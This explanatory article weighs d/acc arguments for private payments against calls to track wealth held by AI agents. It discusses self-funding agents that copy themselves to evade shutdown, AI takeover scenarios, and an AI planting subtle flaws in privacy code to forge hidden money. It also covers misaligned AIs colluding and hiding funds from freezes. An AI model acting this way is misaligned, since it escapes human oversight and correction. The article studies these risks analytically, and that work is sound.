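# Financial privacy in defensive accelerationism (d/acc) and the tracking of wealth held by AI systems

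## What d/acc is, how payments are watched, and what counts as AI wealth

Financial privacy is the ability to hold and move money without third parties seeing who paid whom, or how much. Cryptographers have built tools that make this possible online. Supporters of defensive accelerationism (d/acc), a view about which technologies society should speed up, consider these tools protective. Others fear that AI systems could accumulate money on their own, and want the transactions, accounts and programs involved to be identifiable.

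The wish for financial privacy and the wish to track AI wealth can apply to the same wallet. For example, a developer starts an AI agent, a program built around a language model that can plan, use software tools and act over many steps. The agent sells analysis or trades, and customers pay it in cryptocurrency. The money goes to a wallet, and only the program holds the keys, the secret numbers that authorise spending. The program uses the money to rent servers and buy the model calls that keep it running. If the developer loses interest or dies, the program carries on. A regulator or safety researcher might want to know that it exists and how much it has.

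Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, call a program of this kind a self-sovereign agent and give the condition under which it can pay its own way. Over a day or a week, its expected revenue must at least cover its costs:

$$E[R] \geq C_{inf} + C_{tool} + C_{cloud} + C_{tx} + C_{retry}$$

The costs on the right are model calls, outside tools, servers and storage, transaction fees, and the waste from failed attempts. The program can accumulate whatever it earns beyond these costs. Meeting the condition does not make the program hard to stop, because a hosting company can still switch off the one server it runs on. It becomes hard to stop only if it can copy itself to new servers faster than others take the copies down. Qu and colleagues, writing in April 2026, found limited evidence that agents could support themselves for long. They still call self-sovereign agents a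 near-term possibility, but warn that larger models alone will not remove the remaining barriers, such as unreliability over long tasks.

The program in the example uses cryptocurrency because it has no legal identity and would struggle to open a bank account, whereas it needs only a key to use a cryptocurrency wallet. Some sellers of model calls and computing already accept cryptocurrency, and x402, an open payment standard, lets websites charge programs directly.

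### Defensive accelerationism

Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of Ethereum (a blockchain that runs programs as well as recording payments), set out d/acc in *My techno-optimism* (November 2023). The "d" can stand for defence, decentralisation, democracy or differential. Buterin argues that some technologies make it easier to attack people and others make it easier to protect them, and that society should push the second kind, above all where the protection works without a large central authority. His example of a place that favours defence is Switzerland, whose mountains helped a very decentralised country survive. He had some sympathy with the "effective accelerationists", who want technology to advance as fast as possible, but thought they paid too little attention to its direction. He was also tired of plans to save the world that give a few people enormous power and trust them to use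 it well.

He divides defence into four fields. Two concern the physical world:

- **Large-scale physical defence** covers resilient infrastructure, such as the satellite internet that kept Ukraine connected during the war.
- **Biological defence** covers air filtering, rapid vaccines and early detection of epidemics.

The other two concern information, and he separates them by asking how easily reasonable people could agree on who the attacker is:

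- **Cyber defence** is for cases where they could, such as a theft from someone's wallet.
- **Information defence** is for murkier cases, such as misleading posts on social media.

A follow-up essay, *d/acc* (2025), lists neurotechnology alongside these four. Private payments belong under cyber defence, where Buterin puts blockchains and the cryptographic proofs described below. His case for private payments relies heavily on what AI-assisted surveillance would let a government do to its opponents.

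A d/acc supporter may dislike the program in the example as much as any regulator does, but the two disagree about how much privacy everyone else should give up to find it. In the 2023 essay, Buterin treats AI as different from earlier technologies, partly because a very capable system would have reason to acquire resources whatever its goal. In February 2026 a developer, Sigil Wen, announced that he had built an AI that funds its own existence through x402. According to Cryptoast's *Un agent IA autonome qui « finance sa propre existence » avec x402 ?*, Buterin replied that Ethereum exists to free people, and that people gain nothing if something else roams free while their own situation stays the same or gets worse. He added that such a "sovereign" agent still depends on models run by highly centralised companies.

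### How payments are watched now

Ordinary money mostly sits in institutions, which gives governments a place to intervene. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2025) describes banks as a chokepoint where the bank, or the government overseeing it, can monitor a payment, halt it or freeze the account.

Under know-your-customer (KYC) rules, a financial firm must establish who a new customer is, usually from identity documents, and if the customer is a company, the firm often has to ask who owns it. The firm then screens payments for signs of crime, which is called transaction monitoring. Such signs include a run of cash deposits each just below a reporting limit, or money that arrives and leaves on the same day with no obvious purpose. If something looks wrong, the firm files a suspicious-activity report with a government unit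 (in the United States, the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, or FinCEN), and it is not allowed to tell the customer.

The "travel rule" requires the sender's financial institution to include identifying details of the sender and the recipient with a transfer, so that investigators can follow the money from one institution to the next. The United States imposed the rule on banks in the 1990s for transfers of $3,000 or more. In 2019 the Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets anti-money-laundering standards, extended its own version to cryptocurrency exchanges.

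These duties all fall on firms, and a self-hosted wallet involves no firm. A person or a program can generate a pair of keys on a laptop without an application or a compliance check. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) traces the American version of this gap to guidance that FinCEN issued in 2013, which treated exchangers and administrators of virtual currency as money transmitters, but not people who merely use it. Regulation therefore came to focus on the "on-ramps" and "off-ramps", where people change ordinary money into cryptocurrency and back. An agent that keeps its own keys and deals directly with other agents never has to use these ramps, and it has little reason to if it can buy its computing with cryptocurrency.

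The gap has limits. Companies that hold customers' keys ("custodial" wallets) often have KYC duties of their own. Wu (2026) observes in *Where AI meets blockchain* that most agents seem to pay in stablecoins, tokens pegged to the dollar, because they need predictable prices. The two largest issuers, Circle and Tether, can freeze their tokens and do so when sanctions authorities ask. Someone who had identified the program's address could thus cut off its working cash.

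An AI agent's savings might be harder to freeze than the money it uses for payments. Wu describes an experiment in which the Bitcoin Policy Institute gave 36 language models open-ended monetary decisions across 9,000 scenarios. The models chose stablecoins for payments 53% of the time and Bitcoin for long-term saving 79% of the time, and Bitcoin has no issuer who could freeze it. However, the institute promotes Bitcoin, and answers to hypothetical questions are weak evidence of what a deployed agent would do.

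### Pseudonymous ledgers and zero-knowledge proofs

Most blockchains are largely public, although people often assume that cryptocurrency is secret. A blockchain is a ledger, and many computers each keep a full copy of it. On Bitcoin or Ethereum, anyone can read the sending address, receiving address and amount of every transfer. Each address is a string of characters that the user's software derives from a public key, with no name attached. It works like a pen name under which the owner's whole history is visible.

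An address hides its owner's identity only until somebody connects it to a person. If the owner ever sells coins through an exchange that checks identities, the exchange can link the owner to everything the address has done. Even someone who pays a plumber from their main address lets the plumber see the savings held there. In this respect a public ledger is less private than a bank account, which the neighbours cannot look up.

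Anyone can see the exact balance of the example program's address, but because addresses are pseudonymous, the ledger doesn't show that a program controls it or that the same program controls forty other addresses. Measuring the program's wealth would be easy if observers knew which addresses belonged to it. Marino and Juels argue that if observers cannot separate agents' activity from people's, they cannot measure how much harm agents do, let alone stop it.

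Users who want real privacy have to add it. One way is to use a mixer (or tumbler), which pools many people's coins so that outsiders cannot easily match deposits with withdrawals. Another is to use zero-knowledge proofs, which are cryptographic proofs that a statement is true that reveal nothing else.

In Buterin's passport example, a website runs a poll for citizens of one country. A modern passport has a chip that contains the holder's details and a digital signature from the state that issued it. The holder's phone can prove that the state signed the data and that the nationality matches, without revealing the holder's name or date of birth. The website checks the proof against the state's public key but does not learn which citizen is voting. To stop people voting twice, the phone can also produce a code that is always the same for that passport and poll but cannot be traced back to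 the passport. Revealing one chosen fact while hiding the rest is called selective disclosure.

Private payments apply the same trick to a ledger. On Zcash, a cryptocurrency with private transactions, a user can prove that the owner of some coins correctly signed a transfer of them, without showing who is paying, who is receiving or how much. The network can still reject forged and double-spent coins, because it checks the proof in place of the details. Privacy Pools, a more recent design, let users withdraw money unlinkably while proving that it came from an approved set of deposits. (A warning about vocabulary: as Allen and colleagues point out, people in the industry often use "ZK" for proofs whose selling point is that they are short and quick to check, and which may hide nothing at all.)

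A zero-knowledge proof can only be about data that already exists in a form someone can check. The passport proof works because a state signed the passport, and the Zcash proof works because the ledger fixes which coins exist. No office issues a signed document stating that an AI system decides how a given balance is spent, which is a significant problem for anyone hoping to reveal AI control while keeping everything else private.

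### Three ways an AI can control money

AI wealth means money and other assets whose use an AI system in fact decides, whoever legally owns them. The definition doesn't depend on legal ownership because no AI system owns property in the way a person does, so a search of legal owners would find only people and companies. It is harder to see who decides how an asset is used than who owns it. There is no settled way to classify these decisions, but three arrangements cover most cases.

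**The agent holds the keys itself.** The program in the example works this way. The strictest form uses a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read. In *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026), the agent generates its keys inside such an area, so the person who deployed it can neither extract them nor sign in its place. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) briefly describes tee_hee_he, an agent that developers ran with the credentials for its Ethereum wallet and X account stored only inside an Intel enclave, which is a sealed area of this kind. No developer could act as the agent during the run, although a timed release allowed for recovery later.

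Looser forms are probably more common, and they are harder to separate from human ownership. Qu and colleagues sketch three financial arrangements for an agent that makes copies of itself. Each copy might have its own wallet and keep everything it earns. All the copies might share one wallet with the developer, who could then cut off their funds by emptying it. Or each copy might keep a private wallet and pay the developer a kind of tax once its balance passes a threshold. They expect the shared and taxed versions to come first, because those make developers money. If they are right, early AI wealth will be mixed with developers' income. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* also points out that an agent that runs out of money is only bankrupt, and anyone can revive it with a small amount of money.

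**A person or company holds title while an AI decides.** For example, a model might propose trades for a small company's brokerage account, and the director might approve each one without reading it. The broker's know-your-customer (KYC) checks confirm that the company and its director are real, and a beneficial ownership registry, an official record of the people who ultimately own or control companies, lists a real person. These records are accurate, but they don't show that the director has stopped making decisions.

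Marino and Juels's running example involves a similar handover. An operator tells an agent to grow its cryptocurrency holdings however it sees fit, and the agent launches a pyramid scheme. Wu notes that a company that deploys an agent can be held responsible under existing regulation, and that the hard case is anonymous developers on decentralised infrastructure. Wu is right about blame, but a court can know who is responsible for an account even if nobody knows that an AI is running it.

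**The agent spends a person's money as instructed.** Visa and Mastercard have announced products that let agents shop for consumers over the existing card networks. For example, a customer asks for a flight under $400, and the agent finds and buys one. The person decided what the money was for, so this is not AI wealth in any useful sense, even though the agent chose the airline. Most agents that transact on blockchains also work within set limits, such as a spending cap or a list of approved actions.

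The boundary between this arrangement and the last one depends on how much the instruction leaves open. "Book the cheapest train on Friday" leaves the agent almost nothing to decide, while "Invest my savings as you think best" leaves it nearly everything, even though the account and the owner are the same. An agent can also have more power than its formal instructions suggest. Marino and Juels report that an agent named Lobstar Wilde was supposed to tip someone $100 in cryptocurrency and sent about $450,000 worth by mistake.

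People who want AI wealth tracked are interested in the first two arrangements. These are hard to distinguish from the third, because a shopping agent can use the same wallets, stablecoins and payment standards. A payment for an hour of server time looks identical on the ledger whether the agent is buying it for a customer or to keep itself running. Marino and Juels suggest looking for "signatures" in transactions that identify agents, but even a perfect detector of that kind would also flag shopping agents. If there were a million shopping agents and a hundred agents that held money for themselves, it would raise 10,000 false flags for each agent that mattered. These numbers are hypothetical because, according to Wu, there is almost no data on how much agents do on blockchains.

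## Why d/acc advocates defend financial privacy

A detector that flagged 10,000 shopping agents for every agent that mattered would mostly gather records of what ordinary people buy. To a d/acc supporter that is already a harm, even if the people running the detector care only about AI. Buterin has explained why in several essays. He doesn't present the case as a single argument about payments, but its parts fit together roughly like this:

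1. Information about people gives power over them to whoever holds it.
2. AI greatly increases that power, because a watcher no longer needs a large staff to make use of what it collects.
3. No government, company or AI is certain to use such power well for ever.
4. Societies should therefore make people harder to harm, and avoid defences that need somebody to watch everyone.
5. Payment records reveal a great deal about people, and cryptography can now hide them.

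Buterin argues for the first four directly. He also recommends private payments, but most of his examples concern protests, ballots and health data, so applying his premises to private wallets is partly an inference.

### Information and power

In his main essay on the subject, *Why I support privacy* (April 2025), Buterin groups his arguments under freedom, order and progress. His central claim is that "whoever has the information has the power" (quoted in McDonald, 2025, *Web3 Devs Must Prioritise Privacy As Govt Can't Be Trusted*). He concludes that a decentralised society has to avoid central control of information. He also thinks it too optimistic to assume that governments mean well and that culture will keep improving.

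The argument from freedom starts with the "transparent society", an idea popular in the 2000s, whose supporters hoped that if everyone could watch everyone else, officials included, governments would find it harder to abuse their power. According to BlockTempo, a Chinese-language cryptocurrency news site, Buterin thinks transparency did little to restrain governments, while ordinary people lost their privacy. He mentions that someone photographed him in Chiang Mai and put the picture online. He had nothing to hide, but once an act is public, other people can misread it or use it. He also thinks privacy protects more than a few unusual people, since anyone may one day be in a minority.

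The reasoning about the photograph also applies to payments. Suppose someone gives $50 to a legal campaign group in 2026, from an address that others can link to them. If a hostile government takes power in 2034, the donation will still be on the ledger. The donor cannot remove it, and could not have known in 2026 which payments would look bad later.

BlockTempo reports that Buterin also worries that companies will use AI to charge each customer a different price and to predict and steer what people do, until everyone has to think about how each action will look. CryptoSlate's *Ethereum’s Vitalik Buterin says blockchain privacy is critical to humanity’s future* quotes another of his essays, in which he warns that someone who steals health records could blackmail the patient, and that a kidnapper would know from location data where to wait. A list of large cryptocurrency balances with names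 attached would be at least as useful to a kidnapper.

The argument from order is that some institutions, such as elections, court judgments and government procurement, work only if some things stay secret. Suppose a voter has a one-in-a-million chance of deciding an election, and the right result is worth $50,000 to them. Their vote has an expected value of five cents, so a voter who thinks only about the payoff will sell it for $5, a hundred times as much. (The numbers are made up, but the gap is typical of large elections.) But a briber will pay only if they can check how the person voted, which a secret ballot prevents. According to BlockTempo's summary, Buterin uses game theory to argue that such institutions break down if everyone can monitor and coordinate everyone else's behaviour.

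The argument that privacy prevents bribery is much weaker for secret payments than for secret ballots. A briber can't learn whether a bribe worked if the vote is secret, but secret payments stop the police from learning that there was a bribe. To prevent bribery, a judge's deliberations should be private, but the judge's bank account perhaps shouldn't be.

Another argument is that privacy helps progress by making people willing to share data. ForkLog, another cryptocurrency news site, reports Buterin's view that medicine and science need data which people are afraid to hand over, and that cryptography can ease this fear. In *d/acc*, he imagines a city in 2042 that stops an epidemic early because thousands of people contribute readings from pocket air testers. The readings are protected by zero-knowledge proofs and by differential privacy, a technique that adds random noise so that nobody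 can work out what one person contributed. The closest equivalent in finance is the privacy pool, which ForkLog says Buterin recommends because it hides transactions while excluding hackers. Supporters of private payments disagree about whether to exclude anyone. One of Buterin's co-authors on the privacy pools paper wrote in the forum discussion *Ethereum Privacy* that sharing an anonymity set with North Korean hackers makes everyone's money harder to spend.

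Buterin also appeals to history, calling full privacy "the multi-thousand-year historical norm". Blockworks' *Crypto-scale financial privacy is something new* quotes him and disputes that this was true of money. The first financial records were clay tablets, kept in a central place, often a temple, where the authorities could inspect them. Physical money made payments private only about 3,000 years later, and by accident. Blockworks adds that private money on the scale of cryptocurrency is new, and so is crime on that scale.

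The reply is persuasive for large sums. A million dollars in $100 bills weighs about ten kilograms and someone has to carry it, while a private cryptocurrency payment of the same size can cross the world in minutes. So the history of cash supports privacy for groceries and donations better than privacy for fortunes, which are the main concern of people who worry about AI wealth.

### What AI adds to surveillance

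Banks have monitored payments for decades without turning democracies into police states. Buterin attributes this to the limited attention of the people doing the monitoring. *My techno-optimism* cites the Chinese proverb "the sky is high, the emperor is far away" to illustrate that even a despot had to rely on local officials, who could monitor only so much and diluted his orders, so people in some places always had some freedom in practice. Buterin thinks the totalitarian empires of the 1940s were partly a result of modern transport weakening the limits set by distance. AI could also remove the limits set by attention.

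He draws a comparison with OpenAI, which at the time served over 100 million customers with 500 employees, or about 200,000 per employee. He fears that similar technology would let a political elite of 500 people, or even a board of five, control a whole country. He notes that governments already let protests happen and quietly pursue the participants afterwards. With enough surveillance, opponents would have nowhere to regroup, and the regime might last for ever.

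A bank's records may show that a customer bought a train ticket to the capital on the morning of a protest, a phone charger near the square and a bandage that evening. In the past, an official would have needed a reason to look at that customer. A language model could read every customer's records and list those who appear to have attended, without the bank collecting any new data.

In a 2025 warning quoted by The Daily Hodl, Buterin said AI is increasing both the range of things people choose to share and the capacity for centralised data collection and analysis. He added that brain-computer interfaces could eventually let AI read people's minds.

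Private payments would remove one of the easier sources of evidence about protesters, though phones and street cameras could still identify them. In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin describes a compromise from David Friedman's book *Future Imperfect* that he had hoped for, in which people would lose much of their privacy in person but cryptography would preserve or even improve it online. He admits that this is far from guaranteed. Websites increasingly demand logins and block tools that hide a visitor's location, and the firms that run central chokepoints use them to gather information and shut people out. Cryptocurrency appeals to him partly because it lets people save and pay as they once did with cash, without depending on companies that can change their rules on a whim.

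### Armour for the sheep

The main alternative to privacy is a trustworthy watcher who sees everything and stops dangerous people. Philosophers discuss this in connection with the vulnerable world hypothesis, the idea that some future invention could make mass destruction so easy that only extreme measures would prevent it. In *d/acc*, Buterin mentions a thought experiment in which everybody wears a "freedom tag" that constantly uploads video and audio for machines to interpret.

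Buterin argued against this approach in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). *AI 2027* is a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others. In one version, a misaligned AI (one whose goals conflict with people's) takes over and kills almost everyone by 2030. Buterin thinks the scenario gives the leading AI enormous powers while leaving everybody else's defences roughly where they are. He advises doing more to "armor the sheep" and less to "hunt down all the wolves". By armour he means better air filtering, software without exploitable bugs, and AI assistants that run on people's own devices and act in their interests. Hunting down every wolf would require universal surveillance, because every threat would have to be found before it acts.

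He gives two reasons for preferring armour. The first is that universal surveillance needs a single power strong enough to watch everyone. In a world with several powers, none will let another inspect it, and each sees its rivals' security measures as preparations for attack. The second is that a powerful AI could easily subvert a top-down defence system and use it to attack. *d/acc* adds that central authorities can be dangerous even without AI. Buterin's example is Covid, where research funded by major governments may have caused the pandemic and the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne.

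Buterin doesn't apply this to finance, but a financial version is easy to construct. To stop AI systems from accumulating money, governments might build a system that monitors every payment in the world and can freeze any account. An AI that gained control of it would learn who funds its opponents and could cut them off. Even read-only access would let it learn which patterns trigger an alarm. The system would be most useful to the kind of AI it was meant to catch, so its builders would have to be very confident in its security.

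Better security also has an advantage over surveillance here, at least against theft. An AI can get rich by stealing, and secure wallets would prevent that without anyone monitoring payments. In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin points out that anyone who could hack into users' wallets could anonymously take hundreds of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency, yet most of it has stayed safe for over a decade. He argues that a more secure internet reduces the need to invade people's privacy to catch individual hackers.

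Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, a repost of the essay with comments on the forum LessWrong, agreed with several of Buterin's recommendations but disputed this one. He would also rather armour the sheep where possible, but argues that sometimes it isn't. For example, societies deal with murder by catching murderers because giving everyone body armour wouldn't be feasible. He wants to decide case by case. Buterin had conceded something similar in 2023, when he wrote that nobody wants a world where everyone has to wear literal body armour.

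The two disagree less about the principle than about which dangers defensive technology can protect against. It is hard to see what that technology would be for an AI that earns its money. If a program sells good analysis, rents servers and hires a lobbyist, everyone the program deals with has agreed to the deal, so there is no attack to block.

### The Ethereum Foundation's commitment

Private payments now have the support of an institution as well as an individual advocate. In October 2025 the Ethereum Foundation (2025), the non-profit that supports Ethereum's development, published a commitment to privacy. The foundation defines privacy as the freedom to choose what to share, when, and with whom, and compares it to closing a door or casting a secret ballot. It says these protections are often missing online and on blockchains, and that privacy must be part of Ethereum's core for people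 to keep trusting the network.

Building privacy into the core matters because a private payment hides its user only among the other people making private payments, a group called the anonymity set. If private payments are an optional extra that 50 people use in a given week, each user hides among 50, and using the tool at all looks suspicious. Making private payments the default in every wallet would hide each user among millions, without making anyone stand out. It would also hide wallets held by AIs.

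Even people who work on these tools doubt that they are enough. In *The limits of cryptographic privacy*, Narula (2025) gives the example of two people using Signal, an encrypted messaging app, with disappearing messages turned on. If one of them shares a screenshot, the encryption hasn't kept the conversation private. She thinks people in the field talk too little about how privacy technology could lead to bad outcomes, and that the technology probably needs thoughtful policy alongside it. Payments have the same weakness, since a shop that knows its customer can tell someone what the customer bought.

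### What Buterin's programme offers against a rich AI

Buterin expects a very capable AI to seek resources, but none of his four fields of defence is economic. In *d/acc* he gives three ways an AI could take over the world, each with a matching defence: hacking computers (cyber defence), creating a plague (biological defence), and persuading people to trust it or distrust each other (information defence). He doesn't list earning a lot of money and buying what it needs.

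In his reply to *AI 2027*, Buterin says that society-wide defences against a hostile AI depend on three conditions: local authorities that the AI doesn't control must run physical security, the AI must be unable to hack everyone's defences at once, and it must not dominate the information people see. A rich AI could try to undermine these conditions by buying the security contractor that a city depends on, paying for undisclosed software flaws, and funding news outlets. Buterin worries that lazy governments might all come to depend on Palantir, the American data-analysis company, for security, but he doesn't discuss who might own such a supplier.

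The gap may exist because he separates cyber defence from information defence by how easily people can agree on who the attacker is, and ordinary commerce has no attacker. In *d/acc*, however, he proposes two ways to restrain dangerous AI, and both are relevant to AI wealth.

Buterin would make people liable for the damage their AI systems cause, starting with users, because they decide what an AI is used for. He expects this to encourage "mecha suits for the human mind", his term for tools that respond regularly to what a person wants, over self-sustaining intelligent life. The program from the previous section that rents its own servers is a clear example of what he wants to discourage. He also favors user liability because it puts less pressure on companies to impose KYC checks, surveillance and debanking (closing the accounts of customers they consider undesirable).

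If only users are liable, there may be nobody who can pay for a catastrophe, because users may be poor or anonymous. Buterin thinks people overstate this problem, since most of an AI company's customers are neither, and the company will want to sell them products that won't get them sued. But he accepts the point and would extend liability to the companies that deploy and develop AI. He also suggests extending it to the owners of any equipment that an AI takes over, which would give everyone a reason to secure their computers.

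Liability is poorly suited to controlling AI wealth because courts act on damage, and an AI that gets rich by selling useful services hasn't damaged anyone. Strong financial privacy also makes liability harder to enforce, because a victim has to find the person responsible. A d/acc supporter can reply that investigating one harm after the fact requires far less information than monitoring every payment in advance. That is true as long as some evidence survives, but if the developer stayed anonymous and paid for everything privately, the victim may be unable to identify whom to sue.

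If liability proved too weak, Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years, to give humanity time to prepare. Makers of industrial-scale AI hardware would build in a chip that lets the machine run only if it receives three signatures every week, one from each of three major international bodies, at least one of which has no military ties. The signatures would be the same for every machine, so the bodies couldn't authorise one machine without authorising all of them. He thinks this would make it hard to exempt armed forces, which he considers the most likely source of an AI catastrophe. He excludes consumer hardware to avoid putting spy chips in laptops.

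A pause may be the best answer to AI wealth in Buterin's programme, although he doesn't present it as one. Of the things an AI could buy, computing power would most directly make it more capable. A pause would limit rich and poor AIs equally without anyone having to monitor payments, and large data centres are much easier to find than wallets.

However, the pause can't stop one wealthy agent without also cutting off every hospital and company that uses the same machines, so governments would presumably save it for emergencies. It would miss agents small enough to run on consumer hardware, and it would not stop an AI from spending money on people. Any one of the three bodies could also halt the world's industrial AI by refusing to sign, which is a lot of power for one body, given that d/acc advocates distrust central control. Buterin calls both measures temporary, since a laptop can probably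 do in five years whatever a supercomputer can do now.

### Private payments for programs

People who use AI agents have good reason to want the agents' payments kept private. If a woman asks an agent to research a lump in her breast, and it pays several medical databases from her wallet on a public ledger, anyone who can link the wallet to her can guess why she paid them. An agent might make hundreds of small payments in an afternoon, which together would reveal far more than a monthly card statement.

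Existing cryptography could protect her. One design would work like this:

1. She deposits $50 in a program on a blockchain, which adds her deposit to a public list.
2. With each request, her agent sends the seller a zero-knowledge proof that it knows the secret belonging to some deposit on the list, and that this deposit still has money left.
3. The agent also sends a one-time code, calculated from the secret and a counter, so that it cannot spend the same credit twice.

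The seller learns that somebody on the list has paid, but cannot tell who, or whether two requests came from the same customer. This would suit d/acc well, because it protects the buyer's privacy without a trusted company in the middle.

A payment system that hides people's agents could also hide a self-funding program without any changes. The system's proof shows that the sender has a secret, which a program can hold as well as a person can. Buterin was unimpressed by Sigil Wen's self-funding AI, but the system cannot by itself exclude a program like that one.

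Privacy tools may protect AI programs better than they protect people. People reveal themselves outside the ledger when they have goods delivered to their homes, carry phones, convert their salaries at an exchange or boast to friends. A program that buys only computing does none of this, and it can use a thousand addresses without mixing them up. But a program that rents its model sends all its reasoning to the company that runs the model, which might recognise it from its requests. Its hosting provider can see where it runs, and a stranger might trick it into revealing its balance. An agent that ran an open model on hardware it controlled would avoid the first two problems and would be the hardest to find.

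Buterin argues that privacy protects people from shame, blackmail, kidnapping and imprisonment for protesting. His arguments also cover an AI agent that acts for a person, because exposing the agent exposes the person. They give little support to privacy for an agent that acts for nobody, unless it turns out to have interests of its own. The Ethereum Foundation defines privacy as the freedom to choose what to share, which also requires someone entitled to choose.

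Designers could try to reserve private payments for people by requiring proof of personhood, a credential showing that its holder is a unique human. Buterin's passport example shows that this is possible in principle. In *My techno-optimism*, though, he also recommends cryptocurrency as a fallback for users who can't or won't prove who they are. A site can charge these users a fee, which makes spam and mass fake accounts expensive but wouldn't stop a rich AI.

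### If the defences come from the AIs

Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, raised a more basic worry about d/acc in the LessWrong comments on Kokotajlo's repost. Buterin's defences rely on technology that advanced AI would help to build, and in the *AI 2027* scenario all the best AIs belong to one coalition. If a particular defence threatened to block their takeover, those AIs could fail to invent it or produce a bad version.

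The problem Demski raised about vaccines and persuasion also applies to private payments. Suppose an AI writes the code for a private cryptocurrency and leaves a subtle flaw that lets it create coins. Anyone could notice the extra money on a public ledger by adding up the balances, but on a private ledger the forgery might go unnoticed until people together tried to withdraw more than they had put in. By then the AI could have spent a large sum without anyone knowing it had the money.

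Buterin's essay, which predates the objection, contains a partial answer to it. He wrote that defence is unrealistic in exactly those worlds where one actor gets far ahead of everyone else. He would therefore try to prevent such a lead by spreading AI capabilities widely, and he distrusts both the race to beat China and blanket hostility to open-source AI. If several groups have strong AI, one group's AI can check another's code.

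Whether that works depends on how big a lead would be decisive. Kokotajlo thought six months would probably be enough, and would feel better if several companies were within three months of each other. Tom Davidson, another AI researcher, thought a six-month gap mattered less, because building physical infrastructure takes years. Kokotajlo also doubted that any of the companies would have a trustworthy AI, because they wouldn't have time to make one while racing. Demski added that even thousands of leading companies would train their AIs with similar methods and data, so the AIs might all go wrong in similar ways.

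Davidson suggested catching sabotage by asking the AI for its 50 most promising defensive projects, asking human experts for theirs, and treating a good idea that the AI left out as a warning sign. Kokotajlo replied that outsiders could already do this with OpenAI by listing the governance reforms it ought to make and asking why it hasn't made them. He expected that few of the experts' top ideas would be under way, and that nobody would treat this as proof of bad intent. He accepted that things would be different if everyone at the company distrusted its AI.

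The objection is serious for payments, but less damaging than for defences that don't yet exist. People designed and deployed zero-knowledge payment systems before AI could sabotage them, and many independent teams can check the code. Another commenter, Thane Ruthenis, argued that humans couldn't rely even on mathematically verified tools from a superintelligence, because it would exploit errors in the software that checks the proofs. His argument applies mainly to new tools and updates, which is a reason to build the important systems early and change them cautiously.

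The same discussion produced an argument for letting an AI hold money securely. Lukas Finnveden warned that several misaligned AIs might cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide the proceeds. Davidson answered that humans could offer one of them a deal to inform on the rest. Finnveden doubted that a few individuals could give an AI legal rights that later governments wouldn't reverse, but he allowed that an AI with modest wants might be happy with "a big bitcoin wallet". Such a payment would be worth more to the AI if nobody could find or freeze the wallet.

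## Why others want wealth held by AI systems tracked

A wallet that nobody can find or freeze might be a good way to pay an AI that informs on its allies, but it is also what people who fear AI wealth most want to prevent. They argue that money buys computing power, labour and influence, which would help an AI with almost any goal. An AI can earn money lawfully and without hurting anyone, so the police may have no cause for alarm. An AI with $10,000 is easier to stop than one with $10 billion, but people can't stop it early unless they know the money exists. On this view, AI wealth must be visible while it is still small.

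Marino and Juels's argument is about money and lawful trade, and Qu and colleagues explain why an agent with savings becomes harder to stop. The conclusion that AI wealth must be visible early is inferred from these claims, and it is the part that conflicts with financial privacy.

### Money as a step towards other goals

An AI agent raising money for a museum and another trying to win at chess would both benefit from more computing power, and neither could do its job if somebody switched it off. AI safety researchers use the term instrumental convergence for the idea that agents with very different goals would have reason to take some of the same intermediate steps, such as gathering resources and avoiding shutdown. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) points out that many scenarios of large-scale harm from AI become worse if agents do these things. It introduces a benchmark that puts agents in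 realistic computer systems, with files, logs and policies, and measures how readily they take such steps with little prompting. The benchmark is useful because the theory describes rational agents in general, and a language model might not behave like one.

Marino and Juels think that the ability to use cryptocurrency should by itself count as a "dangerous capability", the term evaluators use for skills that suggest a model could do great harm. They argue that an agent can exchange cryptocurrency for goods and services so easily that getting it is almost the same as acquiring resources in general. Some tests of whether a model could copy itself already check that it can set up a Bitcoin wallet. This is a weak test of danger because almost any model that can write code should be able to generate a key easily, while getting money to put in the wallet is much harder.

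Marino and Juels give the example of an AI agent that raises funds through ordinary cryptocurrency trading and then buys computing power to launch cyberattacks. The trading harms nobody, and they think it may be nearly impossible to stop. The company that sells the computing power may mean well and not know that its customer is an AI.

If an AI agent earns its money lawfully, a government that wanted to stop the agent would have to act on what it might do later, which is awkward to justify. If the agent works for a person, the government would also be interfering with that person's income. Someone could therefore support tracking AI wealth and still oppose confiscating it.

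The claim that early intervention is easier is based on how agents could multiply. While an agent runs on a single server, its host can still switch it off. Qu and colleagues describe how an agent whose savings exceed the cost of setting up another server can buy a copy of itself, which can earn money and buy further copies.

An AI agent could become dangerous with very little money. If a second server cost $100 a month, an agent with the necessary skills could start to become hard to stop for less than a teenager earns in a summer job. A tracking system designed to find large fortunes would miss it.

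Buying political influence takes much more money, and here some arithmetic helps. Suppose an agent's wealth doubles every $D$ months, becomes dangerous when it reaches $W_d$, and first comes to anyone's attention at $W_n$. The warning time is:

$$T = D \log_2\left(\frac{W_d}{W_n}\right)$$

If wealth doubles every six months and $1 billion is dangerous, noticing the agent at $10 million gives about 40 months' warning, and noticing it at $100,000 gives about 80. Looking at fortunes a hundred times smaller therefore only doubles the warning. It also exposes vastly more people, since far more of them have $100,000 than $10 million. (The growth rate is invented. Real growth would probably slow down, because a trading strategy that works with $10,000 rarely works with $1 billion.)

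If the concern is that an AI will buy influence, the sums involved favour tracking only very large holdings. Hardly any threshold would be low enough to catch an agent copying itself, so for that risk it makes more sense to monitor servers than money.

### Losing control slowly

The scenarios so far involve an agent that gathers money for itself, but *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control without any AI seizing power. Economies and governments serve people partly because they need people to work and take part in them. As AI replaces people, economies and governments have less need to serve human interests, and votes and consumer choices count for less. These changes can reinforce one another because economic power shapes politics and culture. According to the paper, the result could be an irreversible loss of human influence.

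A pension fund might let a model choose its investments because the model does better than the staff. Other funds might copy it to avoid losing customers, and after ten years AI systems could be deciding how most retirement savings are invested. People would still own every share, no fund would have broken the law, and each may have served its members well, but together the funds would have produced an enormous amount of AI wealth.

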